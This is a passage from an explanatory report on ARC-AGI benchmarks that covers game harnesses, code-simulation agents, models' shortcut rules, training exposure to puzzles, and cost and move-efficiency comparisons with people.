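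The bottom row is harder to explain. At "none" there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter score was still 61 points higher. Either the model did some hidden reasoning anyway, or much of the adapter's advantage came from how it handled the record of earlier moves. The Standard score was also twice as high at "none" as at "low", perhaps because a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. Neither organization has published an explanation.

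Not every model did well on the games in late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had similar scores on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, 83.9% and 81.7%, but scored 72.4% and 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may explain some of that gap, but skill at the puzzles did not guarantee skill at the games.

### Programs that simulate a game

While the foundation kept its own harnesses simple, other developers built systems that let a model write and run code. Many of these systems have the model write the rules of each game as a program. In ls20, part of such a program might be:

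```
def step(state, action):
    state.player = move(state.player, action)
    if state.player == state.shape_changer:
        state.key = next_shape(state.key)
    return state
```

The model uses the program as follows:

1. It makes a few moves, and the harness records every action and the grid that followed.
2. It writes a program that predicts the next grid from the current grid and an action.
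3. The program replays the recorded actions, and software compares its predictions with the recorded grids. Suppose the first version leaves out the shape changer. It then predicts that the key stays the same at a move where the record shows a new shape.
4. The model corrects the program and replays the record again.
5. Once the predictions match, the program searches for a winning sequence of moves. A common method, breadth-first search, tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on.
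6. The model plays the sequence in the real game. If something unexpected happens, it returns to step 3.

The search doesn't lower the score, because only real moves count. But a program that matches the record may still be wrong about objects the player has not yet touched.

Schema, from a group called Impossible Research, follows this method closely. It scored 99.0% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, keeping the better of up to two attempts at each game. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 95.35%, according to its announcement as quoted by the Hacker News user westurner.

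Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *PRO-LONG*. They gave a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) a complete log of its moves and the resulting grids. Their instructions were about 30 lines long and did not ask for a simulation. With Fable 5, the system scored 94.6% in a single run and 97.4% when the researchers repeated some games and kept the better result.

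The log helped most when the current grid did not contain enough information. In the game m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 with the log wrote its own simulation of the game, searched it for routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2%. In cd82 and sb26, where the grid shows most of what the player needs, both versions did well.

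Fox and colleagues also tested which tools the model needed to make use of the log. These are GPT-5.5's scores on the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Text search added | 27.2% |
| Python added | 38.3% |
| Writing and editing files added | 41.2% |

Python made the largest difference. Being able to write notes and other files added only three points, probably because a model with a complete record has less need for a summary.

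NVIDIA's Agentic Variation Operators (AVO) reached 100% on the public games with Opus 5. NVIDIA first built AVO to speed up programs for graphics processors. For ARC, it chose to have the model play directly from text grids rather than base the system on a program of the game's rules. A persistent memory kept the model's findings, and a supervisor stepped in when the model got stuck or repeated itself. NVIDIA cautioned that the rise from about 30% to 100% does not measure AVO's contribution, because the 30% run used a different reasoning setting and evaluation setup.

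Sergey Rodionov ran the most direct test of whether a program of the rules is necessary. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of one agent:

- The first kept a description of the game in words.
- The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game.
- The third also received regular requests to simplify the program.
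- The fourth also had to make the program reproduce the recorded grids exactly, and received software for checking them.

The fourth version scored highest with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. Requiring a program without the exact check did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 the version that used words did better than the second. Using a better model often mattered more than changing the version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, both the first and fourth versions finished every public level.

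All four versions could run Python, so even the words-only agent could write short programs. The experiment shows that a strong model did not need to maintain a full simulation, but it does not show that the model could succeed without code.

NVIDIA researchers also found that a simpler harness could work well with a newer model. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes replacing six specialized roles and 4,690 lines of checking software with one agent and 50 lines of instructions. The simpler design scored 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A six-role system called DreamTeam had scored 38.1% on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* in May.

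The developers reported all these results themselves, using the 25 public games. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Opus 5 came out after the games did, so their training data might include the games. The scores are useful for comparing methods but are weaker evidence of how well the systems would play unfamiliar games.

### The offline contest

The Kaggle contest tested similar methods on hidden games, offline and without commercial models. Tufa Labs, which had won the 2025 preview, came first with 72.56%, according to Faisal's report on the final results.

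ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes "The Duck", the system that had put the team in the lead at the end of June. The final entry may have differed. The Duck used Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion weights, which played by writing and running Python. It could look at the grid as an image or as text and zoom in on parts of it. Much like the official harness that OpenAI had criticized, it deleted its oldest messages to save space. Deleting them may have done less harm in this case because The Duck stored the state of the game in Python variables.

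The team found that adding hand-made tools hurt the model, which did better when it improvised. Tufa Labs credited its progress to better base models and using images. The third-placed system at that stage also got its best result with its extra components turned off.

But small models did not always make good use of the freedom to write code. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examines another Qwen model in a harness based on a published contest entry, using 100 recorded plays of the public games. The model could state a game's rules but often failed to test them. Making it test more did not necessarily help it finish more levels, because the tests used up its limited compute, and extra exploratory moves lowered the score.

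The contest winner scored 72.56%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness. This shows that a system small enough for the contest's hardware could learn most of the games when it had suitable tools. It doesn't mean that the smaller system was better at learning, because the two systems played different hidden games and Astra could not run code.

### Notation that the models invented

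Some models began to write symbolic notation even though they could not execute it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which the foundation had not seen a model do before. In the spring, GPT-5.5 had noticed mirrored movement in the game ar25 but failed to turn it into a plan.

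GPT-6 Astra used a more compact shorthand. In s5i5, a game about lengthening and shortening colored mechanisms, it wrote the plan `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. The number attached to each verb stands for a color, and the number after `to` is a length. Another s5i5 note, `rotate=(49,18)`, recorded which cell to click to rotate a part. In wa30 it wrote `P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

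Writing this way made sense under the Standard harness because notes were the only part of a model's reasoning that carried over between moves. A short, precise plan is more useful on the next move than a long explanation or a vague reminder.

With PRO-LONG, Astra wrote working software instead. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added separate ones for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

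### Who supplied the symbols?

Defenders of the hybrid claim can cite all of these results as confirmation. Astra's work on tu93 fits Chollet's 2017 proposal for combining networks with programs. Access to Python also raised PRO-LONG's score by 11 points. The models did best when they described a game with explicit objects and rules, as the skeptics had recommended.

The objection is that a trained network chose the objects, wrote the rules and invented the notation, so engineers did not have to build those symbols in. In the official runs, the network also had to apply the rules itself because it couldn't run code. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which gave it better memory but no program for manipulating symbols.

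Marcus had distinguished having symbols from processing them with operations that work for any value. Reflection is one such operation. If a mirror stands at column *c*, the image of an object at column *x* is at column 2*c* − *x*. With the mirror at column 30, an object at 22 has its image at 38, and the same equation works for every other column. A model that writes this equation and substitutes the right numbers throughout a game is generalizing in a way that Marcus's small networks of 1997 could not. Marcus had wanted symbols for this kind of generalization, although a score doesn't show whether the network's internal calculation is equally general.

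There is therefore good evidence for the hybrid claim if it means that explicit rules help, but strong evidence against Marcus's version, which says that designers must add symbolic machinery to a network. Chollet's position is harder to classify because he had also expected future systems to learn such machinery for themselves.

### Is the harness part of the system?

The foundation argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which gives a model all the information it needs and leaves it to decide what to remember. A more elaborate harness can contain its developers' knowledge of the benchmark. On the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, the company Symbolica reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games with Symbolica's harness, after scoring about 0.2% without it (*From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In the Hacker News discussion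 *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objected that the harness was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific", citing its prompts.

This objection does not apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains nothing about ARC and relies on features that OpenAI's customers can use in other work. People also keep their thoughts from one move to the next, and a test that erased a person's reasoning after every key press would measure note-taking as much as learning. The Next Web is right that an assembled system, rather than the model alone, scored 99.9%. But OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products, so that system is closer than the model alone to what people use.

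A reasonable test in less clear cases is whether the software works outside the ARC games. PRO-LONG also works on NetHack, the dungeon game that Marcus had cited in 2022. Fox and colleagues let GPT-5.6 play five games in a row with the same log, and its best progress score averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. AVO passes a similar test because its design came from a different kind of work. Instructions written around the ARC games are better counted as help from the developers.

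Even a general harness can make the comparison with people unfair. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the foundation treats PRO-LONG's results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Provider Adapter runs are closer to the human test because they add memory but not code.

### How much of the skeptics' case survived

The launch scores greatly understated what the models of that time could learn, though they had looked like strong evidence for the memorization claim. PRO-LONG scored 42.4% on the public games with Opus 4.6, which had scored below 1% on the hidden games at launch. Opus 4.6 came out before the full set of games, although at least one of them, ls20, had been online since 2025. A model that could succeed only on problems close to its training data should not have done so well, even with a record of its moves.

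A skeptic can answer that Opus 4.6 needed code to do this, which would support the hybrid claim instead. Later models succeeded without code, but their developers had months to create practice games in the new format, which raises a different doubt. The Decoder reports some evidence for this doubt from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of the foundation replied that one weak game could be an isolated setback, and Ning later said that Opus 5 had shown broader but much smaller gains.

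The results so far don't include a model that scored highly on a new format without code. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in the *DiG-bench* study, but the text versions of the games removed the difficulty of reading the grids. These results make the strict memorization claim hard to maintain, though a milder claim, that models learn much more reliably after practice on similar games, remains plausible.

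The scaling claim held up better. Adding memory nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing its weights, so size alone did not explain the early failures. The later rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from a new model, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to combined advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Nobody outside the company can tell what a larger network alone would have achieved.

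## Whether correct answers come from the intended rule

ARC gives full credit for a correct grid, even if the solver used the wrong rule. In December 2024, Melanie Mitchell questioned whether o3 was finding the intended rules, and her group at the Santa Fe Institute has since run experiments on the question. A model that has trained on enough similar puzzles may also recognize a rule instead of working it out.

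### How a wrong rule can give a right answer

In the worked puzzle from the first section, the shape with more cells takes the color of the smaller shape, and the smaller shape disappears. But in all three examples the shape that disappears is also a straight line, if a single cell counts as a very short one. The same is true of the test input. A solver could therefore follow the rule "erase the line and give its color to the other shape" and get everything right. The two rules disagree only on a fresh input in which the line has more cells than the other shape:

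```
input          intended rule    line rule
7 7 7 7 7      2 2 2 2 2        . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .        . . . . .
. 2 2 . .      . . . . .        . 7 7 . .
. 2 2 . .      . . . . .        . 7 7 . .
```

The line rule is reasonable, since nothing in the examples excludes it. A puzzle with three examples nearly always allows several rules, and the "intended" one is the one its designer had in mind. Most ARC tasks have a single test input, which exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers on it.

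In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022), Victor Odouard and Mitchell tested whether an early program that had solved a task could also solve new puzzles about the same idea. The program, which came second in the 2020 contest, had solved one public task about the top and bottom of a grid and another about moving objects to a boundary. It solved only 29% of the new puzzles about the first idea and 8% of those about the second.

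*The ConceptARC Benchmark* extended this approach to 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". It has ten tasks per concept and three test inputs per task, for 480 inputs in all. A shortcut might work on one input but is unlikely to work on all 30 for a concept. With three guesses per input, the 415 participants averaged 91%, compared with 51% for Wind's winning program from 2020 and 19% for GPT-4. People's mistakes were often near misses, such as copying an object correctly but deleting the original.

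### Asking reasoning models for their rules

Reasoning models later caught up with people on ConceptARC, so their scores no longer distinguished them from people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked three models to state the rule along with the grid. The researchers sorted the models' rules, and rules people had written for the 2023 study, by hand into those the designers intended, those that fit the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

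The table gives the results for grids written as digits, with one attempt per input. The models used a medium reasoning setting and could run Python.

| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 73% |
| Of those, intended rule | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 91.1% |
| Of those, unintended rule that fits | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.9% |
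| Of those, rule that does not fit | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 5.0% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The paper reports 7% for people, but its total includes the 19% of human answers whose rules the researchers couldn't classify. Excluding those answers gives the 9% shown in the table.

Some of the models' shortcuts used the arbitrary numbers that stand for colors. One puzzle required picking the middle color of a row. Claude found the values that appeared least often, sorted them by number and took the second smallest, which gave the right answer. Another puzzle required finding the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the shape that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. That rule worked on all three test inputs, but it would fail if the bottom shape were solid.

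The published percentages also give an estimate of how often shortcuts fail. o3's stated rule was the intended one for about 275 inputs, and 96% of those output grids were correct. For about 137 inputs, its stated rule fit the examples but was not the intended one, and only 55% of those grids were correct. Checking the grid for a single test input therefore detected nearly half of the shortcuts.

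A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's output grid in 92% to 98% of the text cases they could check. But when the intended rule and a shortcut give the same grid, a match doesn't establish which one the model used. The labels were also unstable, because when the researchers ran 48 of the inputs three times, each model's rule received the same label every time in only about 55% of cases. People had seen the puzzles as pictures, so nobody knows whether they would also have used numerical shortcuts if given rows of digits.

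When the models received the puzzles as images, their scores understated how often they had found the intended rule. o3 with Python drew 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the inputs. Gemini drew 5.8% correctly and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Earlier models had made similar errors, finding the rule in some ARC puzzles but losing track of rows and columns.

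### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than complete one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five other uses. In the worked puzzle, they would be:

- writing a program that applies the rule to any suitable input
- judging whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule
- inventing a new pair that follows it
- repairing a faulty pair, for example one in which the smaller shape is still there
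- working backward from an output to an input that could have produced it

The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", a term that Mancoridis and colleagues introduced in 2025 for when a model can define a concept but fails to use it. The researchers tested five models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and on 50 new handmade tasks. A model passed a task only if it succeeded at all five uses, each in a separate conversation.

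| Model | Public tasks: usual grid | Public tasks: all five uses | New tasks: usual grid | New tasks: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Much of the large drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. A solver that succeeds 90% of the time at each of five independent tests passes all five only 59% of the time. GPT-5.4 averaged 81% on the five uses of the public tasks, close to its 84.2% on the usual grid. The models' ranking is more informative than the size of the drop. Kimi produced the fewest correct grids but beat MiniMax by 18 points on all five uses, a real difference that the usual score did not show.

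Beger and colleagues also compared testing different uses with repeating the same one, on 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses. Testing each use once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing one use five times did so in 20.2%. Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of the failures, which suggests that the model was unreliable more than that it could apply the rule in only one way.

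The paper puts more weight on self-contradiction. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer elsewhere, the answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time on the public tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any wrong answer must disagree with a fully correct program. The error rates are more informative. According to the paper's counts, models that had written a correct program still misjudged 7% of the pairs, and got 16% of the invented pairs and 10% of the backward problems wrong. People would make such slips too, but the study has no human results for comparison. The researchers kept a new task if at least one colleague could solve it, and they did not ask people to attempt the five uses.

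Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best. In July 2026, ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 53% and 3% for the released version of o3. The three American models in *PotARCin* had barely scored on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The researchers also mostly used low reasoning settings. Turning off Claude's thinking lowered its result on all five uses from 37.6% to 21.8%, so allowing more thinking might have raised the scores.

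The ConceptARC results suggest a rough limit on how often newer models rely on shortcuts. If shortcuts failed as often on ARC-AGI-1 as o3's did on ConceptARC, a model that solves 98.5% of the tasks could be relying on them for at most about 3% of tasks with one attempt per task, or 8% with two independent attempts. The limit would be higher if newer models found shortcuts that fail less often.

### Signs of practice on ARC puzzles

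Gemini 3 Deep Think matched two digits to their ARC colors without any hint in its prompt, which is the best-known sign that models have practiced on ARC. Picking two different colors at random from ten would give the right match one time in 90, so the model had almost certainly learned ARC's color code. But that code appears in public software and in many papers about ARC, so the model could have learned it without seeing a hidden task or practicing on thousands of public ones.

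There is more direct evidence that companies train on the puzzles. OpenAI acknowledged using public tasks for the o3 preview, and according to *PotARCin*, Anthropic reports in its documentation that it trained Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1 data.

Beger and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such exposure by replacing the ten digits that stand for colors with symbols such as `!`, `&` and `@`. GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers concluded that the model relied too heavily on the usual notation. But it might also read punctuation less reliably than digits, whether or not its training included ARC tasks. Shuffling the digits would have been a cleaner test, because it changes which digit stands for which color but keeps the text equally easy to read. Even with the symbols,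 GPT-5.2 solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so familiar notation explains only part of its score.

Chollet and colleagues call the broader problem "knowledge-dependent overfitting". In ordinary overfitting, a model learns the details of particular training examples and does poorly on new ones. A reasoning model can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from those it knows. If the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, heavy practice on the public kind will also raise the hidden score, without giving the model a general ability to handle novelty. Chollet and colleagues believed that this had happened with the grid puzzles but could not say how much it had raised the scores.

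Hidden tasks do not prevent this kind of practice. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* did almost as well on semi-private tasks as on public ones. It also scored 94.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which its developer had not used in designing it. These results make leaked answers an unlikely explanation, but they give little evidence about whether practice helped, because practice would raise public and hidden scores together. The same applies to Yi-Chia Chen's score of 91.25% in the 2026 offline contest.

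### When practice removes the novelty

Developers can now make practice puzzles in almost any quantity. The simplest method produces new examples of known rules. RE-ARC, a collection of programs by Michael Hodel, generates unlimited examples for each of the 400 original training tasks (Ingram and Merritt, 2025, *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*). These examples teach a model those 400 rules thoroughly but do not show it new ones. Other generators create new rules by combining parts of old ones, which brings the training data much closer to the hidden tasks.

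How much closer depends on how many steps a rule has. Suppose every rule is a chain of basic operations from a list of 40. There are 1,600 possible chains of two operations, so a million practice puzzles would cover each chain about 600 times, and a model could recognize the rule in almost any test puzzle of this type. There are about 102 million chains of five operations, and a million puzzles would cover at most 1% of them. A model would know all the operations but would usually have to combine them in a way it had never seen.

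Practice therefore makes puzzles less novel gradually, and simple puzzles lose their novelty sooner. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks are simple in this sense, needing only one or two steps of reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 tasks require combining more steps, so a high score there is still some evidence that a system can put familiar pieces together. In Chollet's terms, practice builds part of the solution into the system beforehand and leaves less for it to work out.

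Training on puzzles does not by itself guarantee a high score. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes attempts to train open models for ARC-AGI-2, some of which used 95,993 artificial puzzles. A version trained on 1,920 real and 5,580 artificial tasks scored about 28%, far below Chen's result. Ingram and Merritt trained a tiny network on RE-ARC and got 2.34% of grids right on artificial puzzles but 0.34% on ARC-AGI-2. They blamed the design of networks of this kind and predicted that more data would not raise their accuracy beyond a certain limit. Far larger language models have since passed 90%, so the tiny network's low score was weak evidence of a general limit.

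The 50 new tasks in *PotARCin* are a better check on the effect of practice, because outsiders made them after the models' release. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64% of them, compared with about 69% of the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers judged their tasks easier than ARC-AGI-2, so one would have expected a higher score. Claude's familiarity with the style of ARC's designers could explain the difference. But Claude had only one attempt and a low reasoning setting on the new tasks, and the researchers didn't measure the tasks' difficulty with a proper human study.

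The foundation's remedy, recommended in *ARC-AGI-3*, is to make hidden tasks different in kind from the public ones. This restores novelty only temporarily, because demonstrating a new format publicly gives developers something to imitate.

### How far this rescues the memorization claim

The shortcut studies support the memorization claim less than they seem to. When o3 used a rule that treated the color with the largest number as special, it had found a pattern in the examples in front of it and applied it to a new grid, rather than recalling the rule from a similar puzzle. That is generalization from a few examples, though models often generalize differently from people. The studies are good evidence that the models of 2025 lacked some humanlike abstractions, which was Mitchell's main concern, but a model can lack those without being limited to what it has memorized.

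Shortcuts also work less well in ARC-AGI-3's games than in the grid puzzles, because each level retests what the player learned on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 with a false theory about teleporting and then got stuck on the second. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes Greg Kamradt's view that replays are better than scores for judging whether a model's reasoning will carry over to new situations. This is true of isolated early wins, but a model is less likely to get a very high score across many levels by accident. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games, so the rules it used, whatever they were, nearly always kept working on later levels.

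The evidence that models were trained on similar puzzles helps the skeptics more, because it gives them a plausible reason to discount the near-perfect grid scores of 2026. The results on new tasks and unfamiliar symbols also suggest that models do better on puzzles in a familiar style. These findings support the milder claim that networks generalize much more reliably near their training data than far from it, but they do not restore the strict claim that networks succeed only near it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about two-thirds of a set of puzzles that did not exist when Anthropic trained it. A skeptic could count those puzzles as "close to the training data" because they use colored grids, but hardly any result could then refute the strict claim.

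## Efficiency compared with people: money, training data and actions

A model can find the intended rule in every puzzle and still use far more resources than a person would. The efficiency claim is about those resources, and the result depends on whether the comparison uses money, moves in a game or training data. Each comparison requires knowing how well people do.

### How often people solve the puzzles

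In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 1,729 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most participants got five random puzzles, with three guesses at each, and about ten people tried each puzzle. On the evaluation set, participants solved 47.8% on the first guess, 60.2% within two guesses and 64.2% within three.

Individual results varied widely around these averages, with a third of the participants solving every evaluation puzzle they tried and a sixth solving none. A quarter left before finishing, so LeGris and colleagues calculated that the true average could be from 55.9% to 68.9%. Participants earned $10 for about half an hour, and the researchers warned that different pay or a different group might have changed the result.

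They expected another finding to hold up better. 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one participant, and more than 90% by at least three. This shows what people can do, while the average shows how a typical online worker performs for a particular fee.

For its later versions, the foundation kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. *ARC-AGI-2* describes a panel of 407 members of the public who solved 62% of the test inputs they tried. On the tasks the foundation kept, they solved 66%, or 75% when averaged by task. The participants' occupations, programming skill and mathematical background made no clear difference to their results.

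A puzzle can meet the two-person requirement even if most people fail it. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 30% chance of solving it, there is an 85% chance that at least two succeed. Pooling results also helps machines, as it did with the entries in the 2020 contest.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts at the games by 486 people at a testing center in San Francisco. The foundation's post on the human study gives 458 people. In ARC Prize's published data for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did. In many of the unfinished plays, people completed most of the levels, so 42% understates how much they learned.

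| | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, public games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 64.2% of puzzles, three guesses | 66% of test inputs | 42% of games finished |
| Pooled success | At least one person solved 98.8% | At least two people solved each task | At least two people finished each game |

The average human score is slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, although the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder. One likely reason is that pay motivated the ARC-AGI-2 panel, whose members earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each task solved.

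Leading models now beat the average participant on all three versions. In December 2024, the o3 preview scored 82.8% on a set of public puzzles, while people had solved 60.2% of the same puzzles within two guesses. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, above both of the panel's averages.

### The cost of a grid puzzle

In December 2025, ARC Prize lowered its estimate for the larger o3 run from about $30,000 per task to $4,560, using the price of OpenAI's o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The table shows how the cost per ARC-AGI-1 task fell after that run.

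| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low setting | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, max setting | 92.5% | $2.33 |

Willison quotes the foundation's calculation that GPT-5.2 Pro was about 390 times as efficient as the o3 preview. Using the $30,000 estimate for the o3 preview, the ratio would have been about 2,600. By ARC Prize's figures, Claude Opus 4.8 at its low setting matched the o3 preview's best score about a year and a half later, for roughly one seven-thousandth of the price.

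Costs have fallen much more slowly on other tests. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance fell about 13-fold per year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the cost would fall less than 50-fold in a year and a half. ARC's decline looks steeper partly because it is measured from the larger o3 run, which was very expensive. Practice on ARC-like puzzles may also have helped later models reach the answer with less reasoning.

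ARC Prize estimated that hiring a person costs roughly $5 per task. The human panel's base pay works out to between $4 and $6 per test input attempted. GPT-5.2 Pro cost more than twice ARC Prize's estimate, but Opus 4.8 cost less than the estimate even at its highest setting. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.8 scored 72.1% at $2.74 per task.

Offline systems are cheaper still. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a contest limit of about 42 cents per task. Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 ran under that limit and cost less than a tenth of the human fee.

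Systems that cost very little to run usually score low. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* describes BDH-CQ, a network with 150 million weights that scored 29.5% in August 2026 at $0.0007 per task.

ARC Prize (2025) wrote that improving accuracy on the grid puzzles had become mostly an engineering problem, while improving efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. Measured by price per answer, machines became more efficient than paid human testers within months. These prices exclude most of what developers spent on training.

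### The cost of a game

The games are still more expensive for machines than for people. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's best run, which scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, cost $18,817. That is about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

Astra therefore cost about 27 times as much as people per game attempted. But people often failed, and Astra almost never did. If people finish 42% of the games they try, as they did on the public set, each finished game costs about $35 in fees and bonuses, and Astra cost about ten times as much per finished game. This estimate is rough because the public and semi-private games may differ in difficulty.

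With the Provider Adapter, Astra cost $17,332 to run at its highest reasoning setting and $23,457 with reasoning set to "none". Each move is a separate paid request, so a model that reasons longer but needs fewer moves can cost less overall. The adapter's better memory also saved money. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter than with the Standard harness.

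The foundation also compared these prices with the energy a person's brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 90 minutes of thinking would cost about 0.6 cents at household electricity prices, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing that with Astra's $342 would be misleading, because the price of a commercial model has to cover computer chips, staff and research as well as electricity. A fair comparison of energy would require OpenAI to publish how much Astra used.

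### Fewer moves than the human baseline

Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation expected that the number of moves would still distinguish people from machines. Its staff thought that even a model able to finish a game might need much more trial and error than a person. The 2025 preview results fit that expectation, since the winning program made an enormous number of moves.

With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that the difference between models was closer to all or nothing than it had expected. Brute-force programs still waste moves, but once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

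People who got stuck on a level don't count toward its baseline, and momom2 objects that this makes people look better than they are. On the last level of bp35, for example, the baseline comes from the only two players who finished the game. Astra's result is more impressive because Astra beat the players who succeeded.

Other features of the comparison favor Astra. The testers earned their bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they took, so they had little reason to avoid careless ones. They also had only about 20 minutes per game, while Astra could reason at length before every move without lowering its score. Even without running code, it could work out in text what a person might use moves to find out.

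The median is also a modest standard. Astra's 96.0% does not measure how often it would have beaten the best first-time player on each level, or the second-best, which was the foundation's original baseline.

Astra needed about half as many trials as people, though careless play could explain part of that difference. Within a game, the claim that machines need far more trials than people is therefore wrong about the best models of late 2026. The action count does not include any practice Astra had on similar games before the test.

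### Networks that learn only from ARC

All the commercial models in these comparisons had been trained on enormous amounts of text before they were given a puzzle. A few researchers have instead trained small networks from random weights, using little data besides ARC.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) drew attention to this approach in 2025. It has two linked parts, one updating slowly and the other quickly, and it revises its answer several times. In ablation tests, the foundation removed or replaced parts of HRM. Replacing the two-part design with an ordinary network of similar size made little difference, but repeated revision contributed a great deal.

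Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the idea in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses a single network with seven million weights. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It works as follows:

1. The network trains on the examples of all the puzzles at once. These include the examples from the test puzzles, but not their answers. Each puzzle has its own tag, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the weights.
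2. The network receives an input grid and the puzzle's tag. It also has a first guess at the output and a set of working numbers that serve as scratch paper.
3. It updates the working numbers several times, using the input, the current guess and the previous working numbers.
4. It uses the new working numbers to revise its guess.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 up to 16 times. During training, software compares the guesses with the correct output and adjusts the network to reduce the errors.
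6. For the test input, the network uses the same tag and the same cycle of revision, and its last guess is the answer.

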